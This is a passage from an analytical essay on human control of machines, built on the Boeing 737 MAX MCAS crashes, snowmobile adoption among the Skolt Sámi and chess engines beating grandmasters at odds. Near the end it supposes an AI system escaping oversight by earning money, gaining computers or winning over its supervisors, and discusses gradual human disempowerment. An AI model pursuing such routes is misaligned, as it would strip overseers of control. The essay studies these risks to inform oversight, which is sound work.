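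The switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also cut off the pilots' electric trim while the stabilizer was still far from its take-off setting of 5.6 units. The crew had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working, probably because the air pressing on the tail at high speed makes the wheel very hard to turn. After two and a half minutes, the crew turned the trim motor back on. They trimmed up only briefly, MCAS activated a fourth time, and the recording ended 23 seconds later.

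Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight, and the aircraft exceeded its 340-knot speed limit. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants in the investigation thought pilot performance mattered more than the design, and that the French and American agencies accused EAIB of ignoring or suppressing recorder data. KNKT also found poor coordination in the Lion Air cockpit. But the pilots' mistakes do not excuse the design, because Boeing's judgment that MCAS was safe relied on pilots responding correctly.

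### Pilots as the backup

Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS movement within about three seconds and then trim the aircraft fully back to balance. Its simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees, the original limit, but not the 2.5 degrees Boeing later allowed at low speeds. The tests also didn't include a false sensor reading, or the shaking column and contradictory displays that came with it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

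On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That class did not require the more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. KNKT also points out that such calculations leave out human error, even when the pilots are supposed to contain the failure.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and operators have little practice at it and often little idea of what the automation has been doing. More reliable automation can make the problem worse, because operators get less experience of rarer failures.

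Bainbridge's point about information explains more here than her point about lost practice. The Lion Air captain had enough skill to bring the nose back up 21 times, but he did not know what he was correcting. Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual because it worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and the FAA agreed. As a result, pilots could first learn of the system when it failed. Their ordinary habits could even make matters worse. KNKT notes that each short correction with the thumb switches reset the software and allowed another movement, so a crew could have prevented further activations by leaving the switches alone.

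### Who had meaningful control?

If the pilots did not control MCAS, it is not obvious who did. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to answer such questions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a philosophical paper prompted by debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that people can have meaningful control over a system without operating it directly, provided it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands how it works, and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

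The X-29 did well on both. Its computers moved the canards in response to what the pilot wanted, and its engineers understood the control rules, including how thin the margin was. Its pilot had less direct control than a 737 pilot but more meaningful control.

MCAS failed the tracking condition for the pilots. They wanted to stay in the air and pulled on the column with all their strength, but MCAS did not respond to the column, and the thumb switches only paused it. For Boeing the result is mixed. MCAS served the company's wish to avoid simulator training, since the MAX went into service without it. It served the wish to prevent stalls only when its sensor was right, because it responded to the sensor reading, which could indicate a danger that did not exist. The regulator's reasons appear in the rule that pilots must be able to counter a probable malfunction readily, without exceptional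 skill or strength. MCAS was judged to meet that rule but did not meet it in flight.

Tracing fails in a different way. The Lion Air pilots did not know MCAS existed, and the Ethiopian pilots had only a warning about one of its effects. Many people at Boeing and the FAA understood parts of it. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests and told the FAA's flight-test staff, but it did not update the safety assessment that the FAA's flight-control specialists relied on. KNKT concludes that those specialists may not have known of the change. The FAA had also delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees. So knowledge of what MCAS could do and responsibility for judging whether it was safe were in different offices, and possibly no one had both.

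The tracing condition can be met even if no single person fully understands an airliner, because it only requires someone to understand the behaviour that matters. In this case, that was what MCAS would do with a false reading and a limit of 2.5 degrees. One person with the right documents could have worked that out.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), as Chin and colleagues summarise his account, distinguishes direct from indirect control and robust from unrobust control. The Lion Air aircraft illustrates the second distinction. It flew twice in a row with the same faulty sensor, and the first crew landed but the second crashed. The first captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and he had an extra pilot on board. He had control, but it was not robust because it depended on circumstances that the next crew did not share.

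Nyholm also denies that control is always good. He argues that self-control usually is good, but that control over other people, as in slavery, is not. This worry does not apply to an airliner, because grounding an aircraft does not wrong it.

### Grounding and redesign

Boeing and the regulators had indirect control over the fleet but were slow to use it. Ethiopia grounded its MAX aircraft on the day of the second crash, China a day later and the FAA on 13 March, according to Fehrm (2020), in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. The FAA's grounding came 135 days after the Lion Air crash.

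David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that partly explains such delays. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. MCAS fits the second half of this dilemma well. Using both sensors from the start would have been cheap, since every MAX already carried two. By the time of the Lion Air crash, roughly 250 MAX aircraft were in service, and the authorities chose to warn pilots rather than ground the fleet.

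The first half fits less well, because the danger was foreseeable. KNKT notes that 737s had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in the previous 17 years, mostly because of failures in the angle-of-attack sensors, and says that Boeing should have assessed such failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* cites a finding that schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing compromised safety. So some of the ignorance that Collingridge treats as a fact about new technology resulted here from choices about what to test.

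The redesign took 20 months. The new software compares readings from the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) also lists a cockpit alert for a faulty sensor and changes to the wiring. Pilots had to train for MCAS failures in a simulator, although Boeing had added MCAS partly to avoid simulator training.

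The authorities also changed who did the checking. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes a review of the proposed fixes by a board of experts, some from NASA and the US Air Force, who had no part in the original certification. EASA, the European regulator, carried out its own extended design review and summarised it in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after concluding that the changes dealt with the safety problems. In terms of tracing, people with the authority to decide now also understood what the system could do.

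### Obedience to the design and obedience to the pilot

According to the argument from machines, people can keep a machine obedient because it does only what its design makes it do. MCAS did only what its design made it do, but that design let a sensor's reading override the pilots. The conclusion therefore follows only if the design makes the machine obey the person in charge at the time. Careful design can do this, as the redesign shows, so a weaker form of the argument holds. It supports confidence in machines whose makers have found out how they fail, which Boeing did only after two MAX crashes.

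The pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch, and then of the aircraft itself. Regulators, at a higher level, could still stop every MAX from flying, and they regained control by doing so, but too late to help the people on the two flights. Higher-level control limits how often a failure repeats, and its effectiveness depends on how quickly someone uses it.

Several features of the aircraft made recovery possible. A MAX could not take off without a crew, so an order to airlines was enough to ground it. Flight recorders on both crashed aircraft captured most of the failures, and investigators retrieved and read them. Every MAX ran the same MCAS software, so investigators could learn from one wreck what was wrong with hundreds of aircraft, and one correction would fix them all. The software also behaved the same way in tests as in service, so engineers could reproduce the fault and check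 that they had removed it.

The aircraft did nothing to prevent any of this. MCAS may have seemed determined to the pilots, since it undid each correction five seconds after they made it, but a timer and a false reading were enough to cause this. After the Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, the software issued a third command, which had no effect. It could not detect that the command had failed, and it had no reason to look for another way to move the tail, as a system with reasons to resist correction might have done.

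## Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi and the idea of technological drift

The 737 MAX pilots lost control of their aircraft, but regulators at a higher level could still ground the fleet. When snowmobiles reached the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people of northern Finland, control failed at the higher level instead. Every driver could steer and stop his own snowmobile, and it had no automation to work against him. Yet within about a decade the community had fewer reindeer, fewer herding families and a new division between winners and losers, and nobody had chosen those results. A snowmobile has no goals, and it doesn't learn or anticipate what people will do. It has only one of the features that might set intelligent systems apart, which is that people came to depend on it.

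### Herding before and after the machine

Finland ceded the Skolts' territory to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and most people from the old Skolt village of Suenjel resettled around Sevettijärvi. Itkonen (2018) reports in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* that in 1951 all of the Sevettijärvi Skolts still lived partly from reindeer. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto did fieldwork there in 1958–59, before the first snowmobile arrived, and again in 1967, so he could compare the community with its own past, which studies of new technology can rarely do.

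Before snowmobiles, herders travelled on skis and by reindeer sled, and stayed close enough to their animals in winter to keep them fairly tame. The first snowmobile in Sevettijärvi belonged to a schoolteacher, who used it for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that they could use snowmobiles for herding.

The herders had good reasons to adopt snowmobiles. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, describe how the machines spread in neighbouring Utsjoki, where four wealthy, young and influential herders bought them in late 1962. Until then, herders might spend several weeks at a time in the backlands and could hold only one or two main roundups a season. With snowmobiles, eight to ten drivers could search a district of 2,000 square kilometres, leave the reindeer they found at an agreed hilltop, and go home for the night. In the 1968–69 season,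 herders used about 40 snowmobiles to gather 5,110 reindeer for six main roundups, and sold 1,750 of them.

A snowmobile cost between $1,000 and $1,400 in 1969, which only the wealthier herders could easily pay. Their advantage forced the others to take on a severe financial burden or leave herding. By 1964 the machines were in general use. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by reindeer sled, who was 70, eventually decided to buy one too.

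In Sevettijärvi the harm was more visible. The political theorist Langdon Winner retells Pelto's findings in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a book about the fear that technology has escaped human control. In his account, the Skolts gave up their close winter herding because the machines seemed to make it unnecessary. The reindeer then turned wild, and only an organised group of snowmobiles could corral them. Fertility and herd sizes fell sharply, possibly because mechanised roundups made pregnant females run too hard. Many families sold animals to pay for their machines, and some ended up with no herd. Former herders became wage labourers or, for the first time in the community's history, "unemployed". (Winner says the snowmobile replaced dogsleds, but reindeer pulled the sleds.) Everett Rogers gives some of Pelto's figures in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*: the average household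 had 52 reindeer before the snowmobile and 12 a few years after it, and about two-thirds of households had stopped herding.

The change was also hard to undo. A family that regretted it could not just go back to skis, because herders on skis could no longer manage the reindeer in the old way. In Utsjoki, herders had sold their draft reindeer to other parts of Lapland, where people raced them. Chin and colleagues count having enough ways to intervene as part of control, and the herders had lost one of those ways by not using it.

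The snowmobile was not the only cause of the decline. Extreme weather in the 1967–68 season starved several hundred reindeer in Utsjoki's Kaldoaivi district, and it may explain part of the decline across the region. By 2002 only a quarter of Sevettijärvi's 220 Skolts took part in herding, but Itkonen blames state policy for much of the later concentration of herding among fewer people. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state paid subsidies only to owners of at least 80 reindeer, although 85 per cent of the local herders objected. Because the government chose that policy, the first ten years of snowmobile use are the better example of a loss of control that nobody decided on.

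### What the idea of a tool leaves out

Winner uses the case in an argument against the ordinary picture of technology, in which using a tool follows a straight line.

1. A person has an end in mind.
2. The person chooses an instrument that suits it.
3. The person uses the instrument in the established way.
4. The person judges the result against the original end.

The straight line describes a single roundup well. The herders wanted to gather reindeer, chose snowmobiles, drove them and counted the animals in the corral. By that measure the machine succeeded. But the last step checks the result only against the person's original goal, and no herder started with a view on how many families should be herding in 1971, so that question would not come up at any step.

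Winner thinks the straight line is the exception in modern life, because few people take part in the whole sequence. Most meet a technology only at its last stage, as consumers, with no say in its goals or design. The Skolts had more say than most because they chose their snowmobiles, but they still did not control the outcome. This is a problem for the tool analogy, which treats AI as an instrument that does only what its user directs. Even if the analogy is right, users could each get what they ask for and still not control the outcome.

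Winner uses "technological drift" for the wider process in which people adopt many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the effects combine in ways nobody planned. He thinks some of these effects can be foreseen. City authorities, for example, could have anticipated rising noise and limited it before it harmed anyone's health. He argues that they did not look because modern societies expect the surprises of a new technology to be mostly pleasant. Their plans therefore include few precautions against unintended consequences, which he describes as "not *not* intended".

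Drift also weakens the usual political remedy. In a democracy, people who share an interest can organise to defend it, but only if they know it is threatened. When technology changes fast, they may find out only after the damage is done, when they can demand little except compensation. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", after the saying about shutting the barn door once the horse has gone. The Collingridge dilemma describes the same problem for regulators.

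The herders did have means of acting together. Each reindeer district in Finland had a fixed limit on its number of animals, which in Kaldoaivi was 7,500 from 1965. A limit on machines, or a rule against driving pregnant reindeer hard, would have been a similar measure. Drift in this case seems to have happened more because the herders had too little time and warning than because it was inevitable.

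Winner's other idea, reverse adaptation, is that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His clearest example is American schools, which began to fit education to a test that was supposed to measure it. Computers could score multiple-choice examinations but not essays, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers said schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it.

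The snowmobile is a weaker example, since the herders bought it for a purpose they already had. But Müller-Wille and Pelto describe something similar in their conclusion. They observe that herding in northern Finland had shrunk from a part of most Sámi livelihoods to the occupation of a professional group, and write that this restructuring "seems inevitable if the mechanization of the reindeer herding is to succeed". Mechanisation had been a means of making a living from reindeer, but in that sentence its success is the goal, and livelihoods have to adapt to it.

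None of this requires the machine to have a will. Winner insists that, despite the trouble with modern technology, someone is still at the wheel, and he denies that "the car literally drives itself". But the straight line no longer describes the relation between driver and car. The snowmobile fits this image literally, since it is a vehicle with a driver.

### Ellul's laws of technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further, claiming in *The Technological Society* that technique has become autonomous and "obeys its own laws". By "technique" he meant all the methods that people have rationally worked out for efficiency, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering.

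In Winner's reconstruction of the argument, people in every field now seek improvements and organise themselves to find them. Each improvement makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine, so the number of techniques multiplies. It hardly matters who makes a given discovery, because somebody will. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray arrived at the telephone independently in 1876. Werner Heisenberg, held captive with other German physicists when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, reasoned in the same way about uranium fission. He said that if Otto Hahn had not discovered it, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

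Ellul then argues that once everyone agrees that the most efficient method is the best one, selecting a method is only a matter of measuring. He writes that a person who does this is not choosing: "A machine could effect the same operation." He denied that anyone's decisions make a difference to the whole, but not that people think and act at every step.

Winner admires the ambition of Ellul's theory but finds several faults in it. Ellul treats science and technique as one thing and ignores the gap between inventing something and using it. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a working steam device in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Winner also suspects that the theory is circular, since anyone who starts by looking only at society as a whole is bound to find that individuals have disappeared.

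The snowmobile's effects varied with terrain, custom and herders' later decisions. This is some evidence against the idea that technique follows laws independent of the people using it, since the same machine should then have had much the same effect everywhere. On the open hills of Kaldoaivi, herders did most of the gathering by snowmobile, while herders in the forests further south combined snowmobiles with skis and dogs. Utsjoki herders stopped using dogs to move animals into the corral, then changed their minds and brought the dogs back. Stammler, in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, argues that the snowmobile never had the same revolutionary impact on the Russian tundra.

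### Whether anyone is to blame

Technological determinism is the view that a society's technology is the main cause of its form and of the changes in it. Winner answers two of its critics early in his book. George Kateb, a political theorist, scoffed at the idea that machines will develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants, and attributed it to fear and hatred of machines. Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry, objected that people may be captives "but only of other men". He thought that talk of a runaway weapons system distracts attention from the officials who run it and makes it harder to stop them.

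Winner grants that his approach is one-sided and that theories of autonomous technology have sometimes accompanied fascist politics. He mentions Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly excused the regime's crimes by pointing to the power of modern technology. But Winner thinks that the more usual ways of talking about politics miss real questions, and that the idea of autonomous technology, though exaggerated, is a useful place to start looking for them.

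Kateb's objection does not apply to the Skolt case, which does not depend on machines having a will. Melman's is harder to dismiss. It fits the subsidy policy after 1995 very well, because the herders could say who had decided what, but it fits the 1960s badly. The first buyers were influential men who persuaded others, but each of them decided only to buy a snowmobile, and no one decided that most families should stop herding.

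Pelto found strong evidence that the snowmobile had changed work and household life, but also that differences between individuals affected who benefited. He thought neither "techno-economic determinism" nor culture alone could adequately explain the change. This is probably the fairest reading of his evidence, because it allows for individual success and failure within a change that no individual directed.

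The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a different criticism in 1984. They argued that social groups shape a technology by disagreeing about what it is for. Young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the Victorians as a thrilling machine, while others saw it as unsafe, and the modern bicycle emerged from the conflict between such groups rather than from any inner logic of bicycles. Similarly, the schoolteacher's fishing vehicle became a herding machine because the herders gave it a new meaning. Winner replied in 1993 that this approach explains where technologies come from but neglects how they affect people afterwards, especially people who had no say in the design. The Skolt evidence partly supports both sides, since the herders decided what the snowmobile was for but could not control the consequences.

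The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to specify when determinism holds in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. He argued that people may have wide freedom in how they use a technology locally, but that economic and military competition narrows the options over larger areas and longer periods. Groups that reject a competitive technology tend to lose out to groups that adopt it, or end up copying them. Winner cites nineteenth-century China as a society that opposed modern technology. On Dafoe's account, a society can make that choice, but only for as long as stronger rivals allow it.

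When people compete, sensible choices can produce a result nobody wants. Suppose two herders share a district. The table gives the first herder's yearly income, in invented units, after paying for any machine.

| First herder | Second keeps his sled | Second buys a snowmobile |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his sled | 10 | 5 |
| Buys a snowmobile | 12 | 7 |

Whatever the second herder does, the first earns more by buying. The second is in the same position, so both buy, and each ends up with 7 when both could have had 10. Better foresight would not change this, because a herder who predicted the whole outcome would still do better by buying. Only an agreement that both could trust would help. In the actual case some herders gained overall, which makes agreement harder, since the early buyers would have had to give something up.

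### Institutions that no longer need people

So far the drift has had a limit, because the institutions that people failed to steer still could not work without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that limit. In its scenario, people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything these systems need. No AI system seizes power, and there is no sudden leap in capability.

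The argument depends on distinguishing two ways people keep such systems roughly in line with human interests. They do it explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Even a regime that doesn't care about its people needs them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the cruellest systems in history eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

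They expect competition to gradually weaken this. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that hand decisions to AI. People would stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which would make the machines more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profited from the change could spend some of the money influencing policy and public opinion. People normally use one system to correct another, such as the state to protect wages, but here all the systems would be changing together.

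Much of this resembles what happened in Sevettijärvi, on a larger scale. The first adopters there gained an advantage that the rest could not ignore, an old skill fell out of use, and those who lost out realised it late. But a Skolt who dropped out and sold his herd could work for wages, because others still needed labour. Even the mechanised roundup needed people on foot and on skis at the end, since snowmobiles frightened the reindeer at the mouth of the corral. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over the rest as well.

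The argument has two weak points. First, being needed has never protected particular groups very well. Finland's need for workers did nothing to preserve the herding life of Sevettijärvi, so the implicit protection was weaker than the paper suggests, even before AI. Second, people do support those whose work they don't need. Many countries pay pensions, although pensioners vote and the workers who fund them expect to grow old themselves. Oil-rich states are a partial test, because their governments can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. Several give their citizens little say, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that existing institutions can outlast the economic need for them, at least for some decades.

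The paper also allows for a milder outcome, which it calls relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy through shares or redistribution but control a shrinking part of what goes on. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. The milder version seems considerably easier to believe, because it requires only that people's share of influence fall while their incomes rise, and rising incomes give them little reason to object.

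*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the scenario as an unintentional risk arising from many agents rather than one. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and support people who lose their incomes. That seems right, though incomplete, because correcting individual systems will not prevent a harm that no single system causes.

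A more critical reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, appeared in August 2026. It examines the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair objection to a forecast, since a long pause would give institutions the time that the herders lacked. AI has shown little sign of pausing so far. But the scenarios also require AI to spread into firms and governments, which is separate from what AI can do. Parliaments and unions can slow adoption even while capability grows, and the scenarios depend partly on whether they can do so under competitive pressure.

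Another possible reply is that AI, unlike a snowmobile, can give advice. An AI system that served the Skolts faithfully might have predicted the decline in their herds' fertility in time for the district to act. This would help with the part of drift that comes from ignorance. It would help much less with competition because, as the table shows, a faithful adviser would still tell each herder to buy a snowmobile. To get a better result, the advisers would have to help the herders reach an agreement and enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues accordingly hold that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough.

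A large part of this loss of control therefore does not require an intelligent machine. In Sevettijärvi, separate choices, competitive pressure, the decay of the old method and the late discovery of harm were enough to cause it, even though the snowmobile did whatever its driver wanted. The argument from machines concerns the relation between one controller and one machine, so even if it is entirely correct about obedience, it gives no reassurance about this kind of loss.

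Intelligence might matter in two further ways. It lets a machine replace people in more kinds of work, so fewer people keep the bargaining power that comes from being needed. It also lets a machine take over decisions as well as labour, including decisions about where to invest, whom to hire and perhaps how to regulate. A herding district could have met at any time to discuss its snowmobiles without relying on them to deliberate. If institutions come to rely on AI for deliberation too, people who want to correct the drift may have to do so through the same systems that contribute to it. Both effects could arise without the AI resisting anyone, because it does the work better than people and others depend on the result.

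## Chess engines, which outplay people and never resist them

Chess programs, known as engines, are far better than people at one kind of thinking, unlike the aircraft and the snowmobile. An IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a serious match between a person and an engine now needs a handicap. Engines' owners still have no trouble switching them off, even though engines also have several of the features that might set intelligent systems apart: they pursue a goal, they anticipate an opponent, and training has shaped much of their play.

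### The size of the gap

Chess players measure skill on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, on which only the differences between ratings carry meaning. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should average this many points per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

For a lead of 400 points, 10^(-1) is 0.1, and 1 / 1.1 is about 0.91, so the stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten, to 100 to 1 at a lead of 800. (AI researchers have since borrowed the scale to compare overseers with the models they check.)

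The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, a gap at which Carlsen would be expected to score about 52% against either of them. In March, the Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 18, then the newest version of the leading engine, between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engines had. Stockfish's developers released version 19 in September and measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. Even without that gain, the highest March rating is 861 points above Carlsen's, and the rating formula predicts that he would score the equivalent of about one draw and no wins in 70 games.

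That calculation shouldn't be taken literally, because people and engines are rated in separate pools, with no common set of games to connect the two scales. Ratings also vary from list to list. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with altered starting positions (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). In *elo ratings in stockfish*, where he was asking how people fare against weakened versions of the engine, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman says that engine ratings are known to exaggerate differences in human terms. Stockfish's developers say the gap can hardly be measured, because a person would first have to play the engine long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins.

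### Why an engine is easy to switch off

Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of its own moves and its opponent's replies. It scores the positions it reaches with a small neural network and picks the move that leaves it best placed if the opponent replies as well as possible. To save time, it discards more than 90 per cent of the moves during the search. An engine therefore does choose its behaviour based on what someone else will do, but it takes into account only its opponent's moves, not what the person at the power switch might do.

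Three limits keep the person who can close the program out of a chess engine's calculations. The engine's goal is a result on the board, and it doesn't score a game as a loss because somebody closed the program. Its actions are the legal moves, typically 20 to 40 in a position, and its output is a move and an evaluation. It represents only the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as the right to castle. Because it doesn't represent a computer or an owner, no amount of searching could find a plan that involves them.

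Hinton's argument about sub-goals holds up well inside these limits. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) learned by playing against itself, and it protects its queen because queens help to win games, not because a programmer told it to. In the same way, a system with a wider picture of the world might protect its own power supply. Leela does not, however good its chess becomes, because it can represent only the chess game. So an intelligent system can develop sub-goals that nobody specified, but which ones it develops depends on what it can represent.

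The owner of a chess engine can lose every game to it and still control it, as could the programmers whose checkers programs learned to beat them. The owner can also change the engine's goal at any time, for example by giving it a different position to analyse. The claim that a more intelligent system would foresee its overseer's moves is true of a chess engine only when the overseer is playing against it.

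### How much a knight is worth

Odds matches, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, are a rare way to measure how much material makes up for a gap in skill. Since 2024, Leela's developers have run versions that start without a knight, a rook or a queen, the strongest piece.

The first match, in March 2024, used a network meant for ordinary chess, and the grandmaster David Navara won it easily. The developers then trained a network for games that it starts a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes its victory over another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that by December it was also beating Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Nakamura then played three matches, each with a different handicap. He drew a very fast one at queen odds and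 lost the other two, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

The best evidence for slower chess is Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which describes a tournament with prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a public challenge in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. The table shows the scores, counting draws as half points.

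| Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's starting time | Human score | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 7 | 3 |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes | 3 | 15 |
| Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Nakamura | Knight | A few minutes | 2 | 14 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes | 9 | 22 |
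| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes | 20 | 14 |

Extra material can make up for lesser skill. Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, beat Leela, an engine he could not have challenged on equal terms. But he was the only entrant with a winning score, even though the others included several grandmasters and Leela started from a position that any strong player would normally resign.

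More time also helps the weaker side. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, played eight games at knight odds with an hour for each. He led 4–3 before the last game, according to a message Blass quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, so he could not lose the match, although stronger players had lost heavily with three minutes. From results at rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that playing slow games instead of fast ones is worth about 600 rating points to a strong human. With plenty of time, a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds. The project values a knight at three pawns at the start of a game and a rook at four, so a player 200 points weaker needs roughly one extra pawn.

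These figures suggest that a large enough advantage in resources, with time to think, can offset a very large gap in skill, which is somewhat encouraging for an overseer. The games themselves are less encouraging. In Jerusalem, everyone who won at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a serious mistake, and then usually won by exploiting several smaller ones. In the queen-for-knight games it often blocked the position, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

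The handicap needed to offset a given gap in skill also changed quickly. An extra knight was more than enough for Navara in March 2024 but too little for Liang nine months later. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, and against such an opponent a missing knight almost always loses the game. The specialised network is better at steering towards positions in which people make mistakes. Leela in effect searches for its opponent's weak points, which the X-29 never did to its controller. An overseer who relied in December on a safety margin measured against the March version would have been badly wrong.

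### Why the exchange rate may not hold elsewhere

Both players in chess see every piece, so a player with an extra rook knows exactly how large the advantage is. An overseer of an AI system may not know what the system can do, or which of the overseer's own safeguards work. But the overseer can hide things too, for example by running unannounced inspections. It is therefore hard to say which side hidden information would help, though it is probably the side that is better at working out what the other is hiding.

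Chance more clearly helps the weaker side. Suppose a player leads by about 800 rating points and has an expected score of 0.99, but a coin toss decides half of the games. The expected score falls to 0.745, normally the result of a lead of less than 200 points. Where luck matters this much, as it may in politics or war, the more intelligent side wins less often than it does at chess. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that games mislead people about superintelligence, and the effect of luck is one reason to take that claim seriously.

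The lack of fixed rules has the opposite effect. A chess player who starts without a knight can't buy one or recruit the opponent's pieces. Outside the game, a system that begins with few resources might use its skill to overcome that handicap by earning money, gaining access to more computers or winning over the people who are supposed to supervise it. But the rules of chess also restrict the human. Nakamura has to take his turn, whereas an overseer can refuse to continue, call for help or cut the power.

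Finally, Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, and a human who loses can play again. An overseer might have only one chance to find out whether the margin was large enough, with no earlier attempts from which to estimate the margin needed.

### Human and engine teams

A person facing a stronger engine can also use an engine, much as the X-29's pilot used computers that reacted faster than he could. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov's 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* describes a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three computers won it, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with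 a machine and a good method was better than either a strong computer alone or a strong human with a machine and a worse method.

The first part of that conclusion was reasonable in 2005 but is hard to defend now. A human partner improves an engine's moves only by overruling it and being right more often than wrong, which someone hundreds of rating points weaker will rarely manage. Engines still make mistakes. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish judged a position to be a practically certain win for White, while Leela, another engine, had foreseen a way for Black to save the game. For checking individual moves, a second engine of a different design is usually a better partner than a grandmaster.

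People still contribute in correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines and players have days for each move. They choose the openings, decide which lines to give more computing time and compare the output of different engines. The benefit seems small, because leading players draw nearly all their games. The draws are partly due to chess itself. Stockfish's developers report that top engines of similar strength draw almost 100 per cent of games from balanced positions, so additional skill rarely changes the result. Engine championships avoid this by starting from openings that favour one side. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports Stockfish's latest win in one such championship, where a panel of people chooses the openings.

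People now add almost nothing to the quality of the moves, but they still control everything else, including whether to play at all. They can do this because the result is easy to check. Even an amateur who cannot say why a move is good can recognise checkmate. The engines also have no interests outside the game, so a team can trust its engine's advice without understanding it. An overseer who used one general-purpose AI system to check another would have neither advantage to the same degree.

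### Models that can act outside the game

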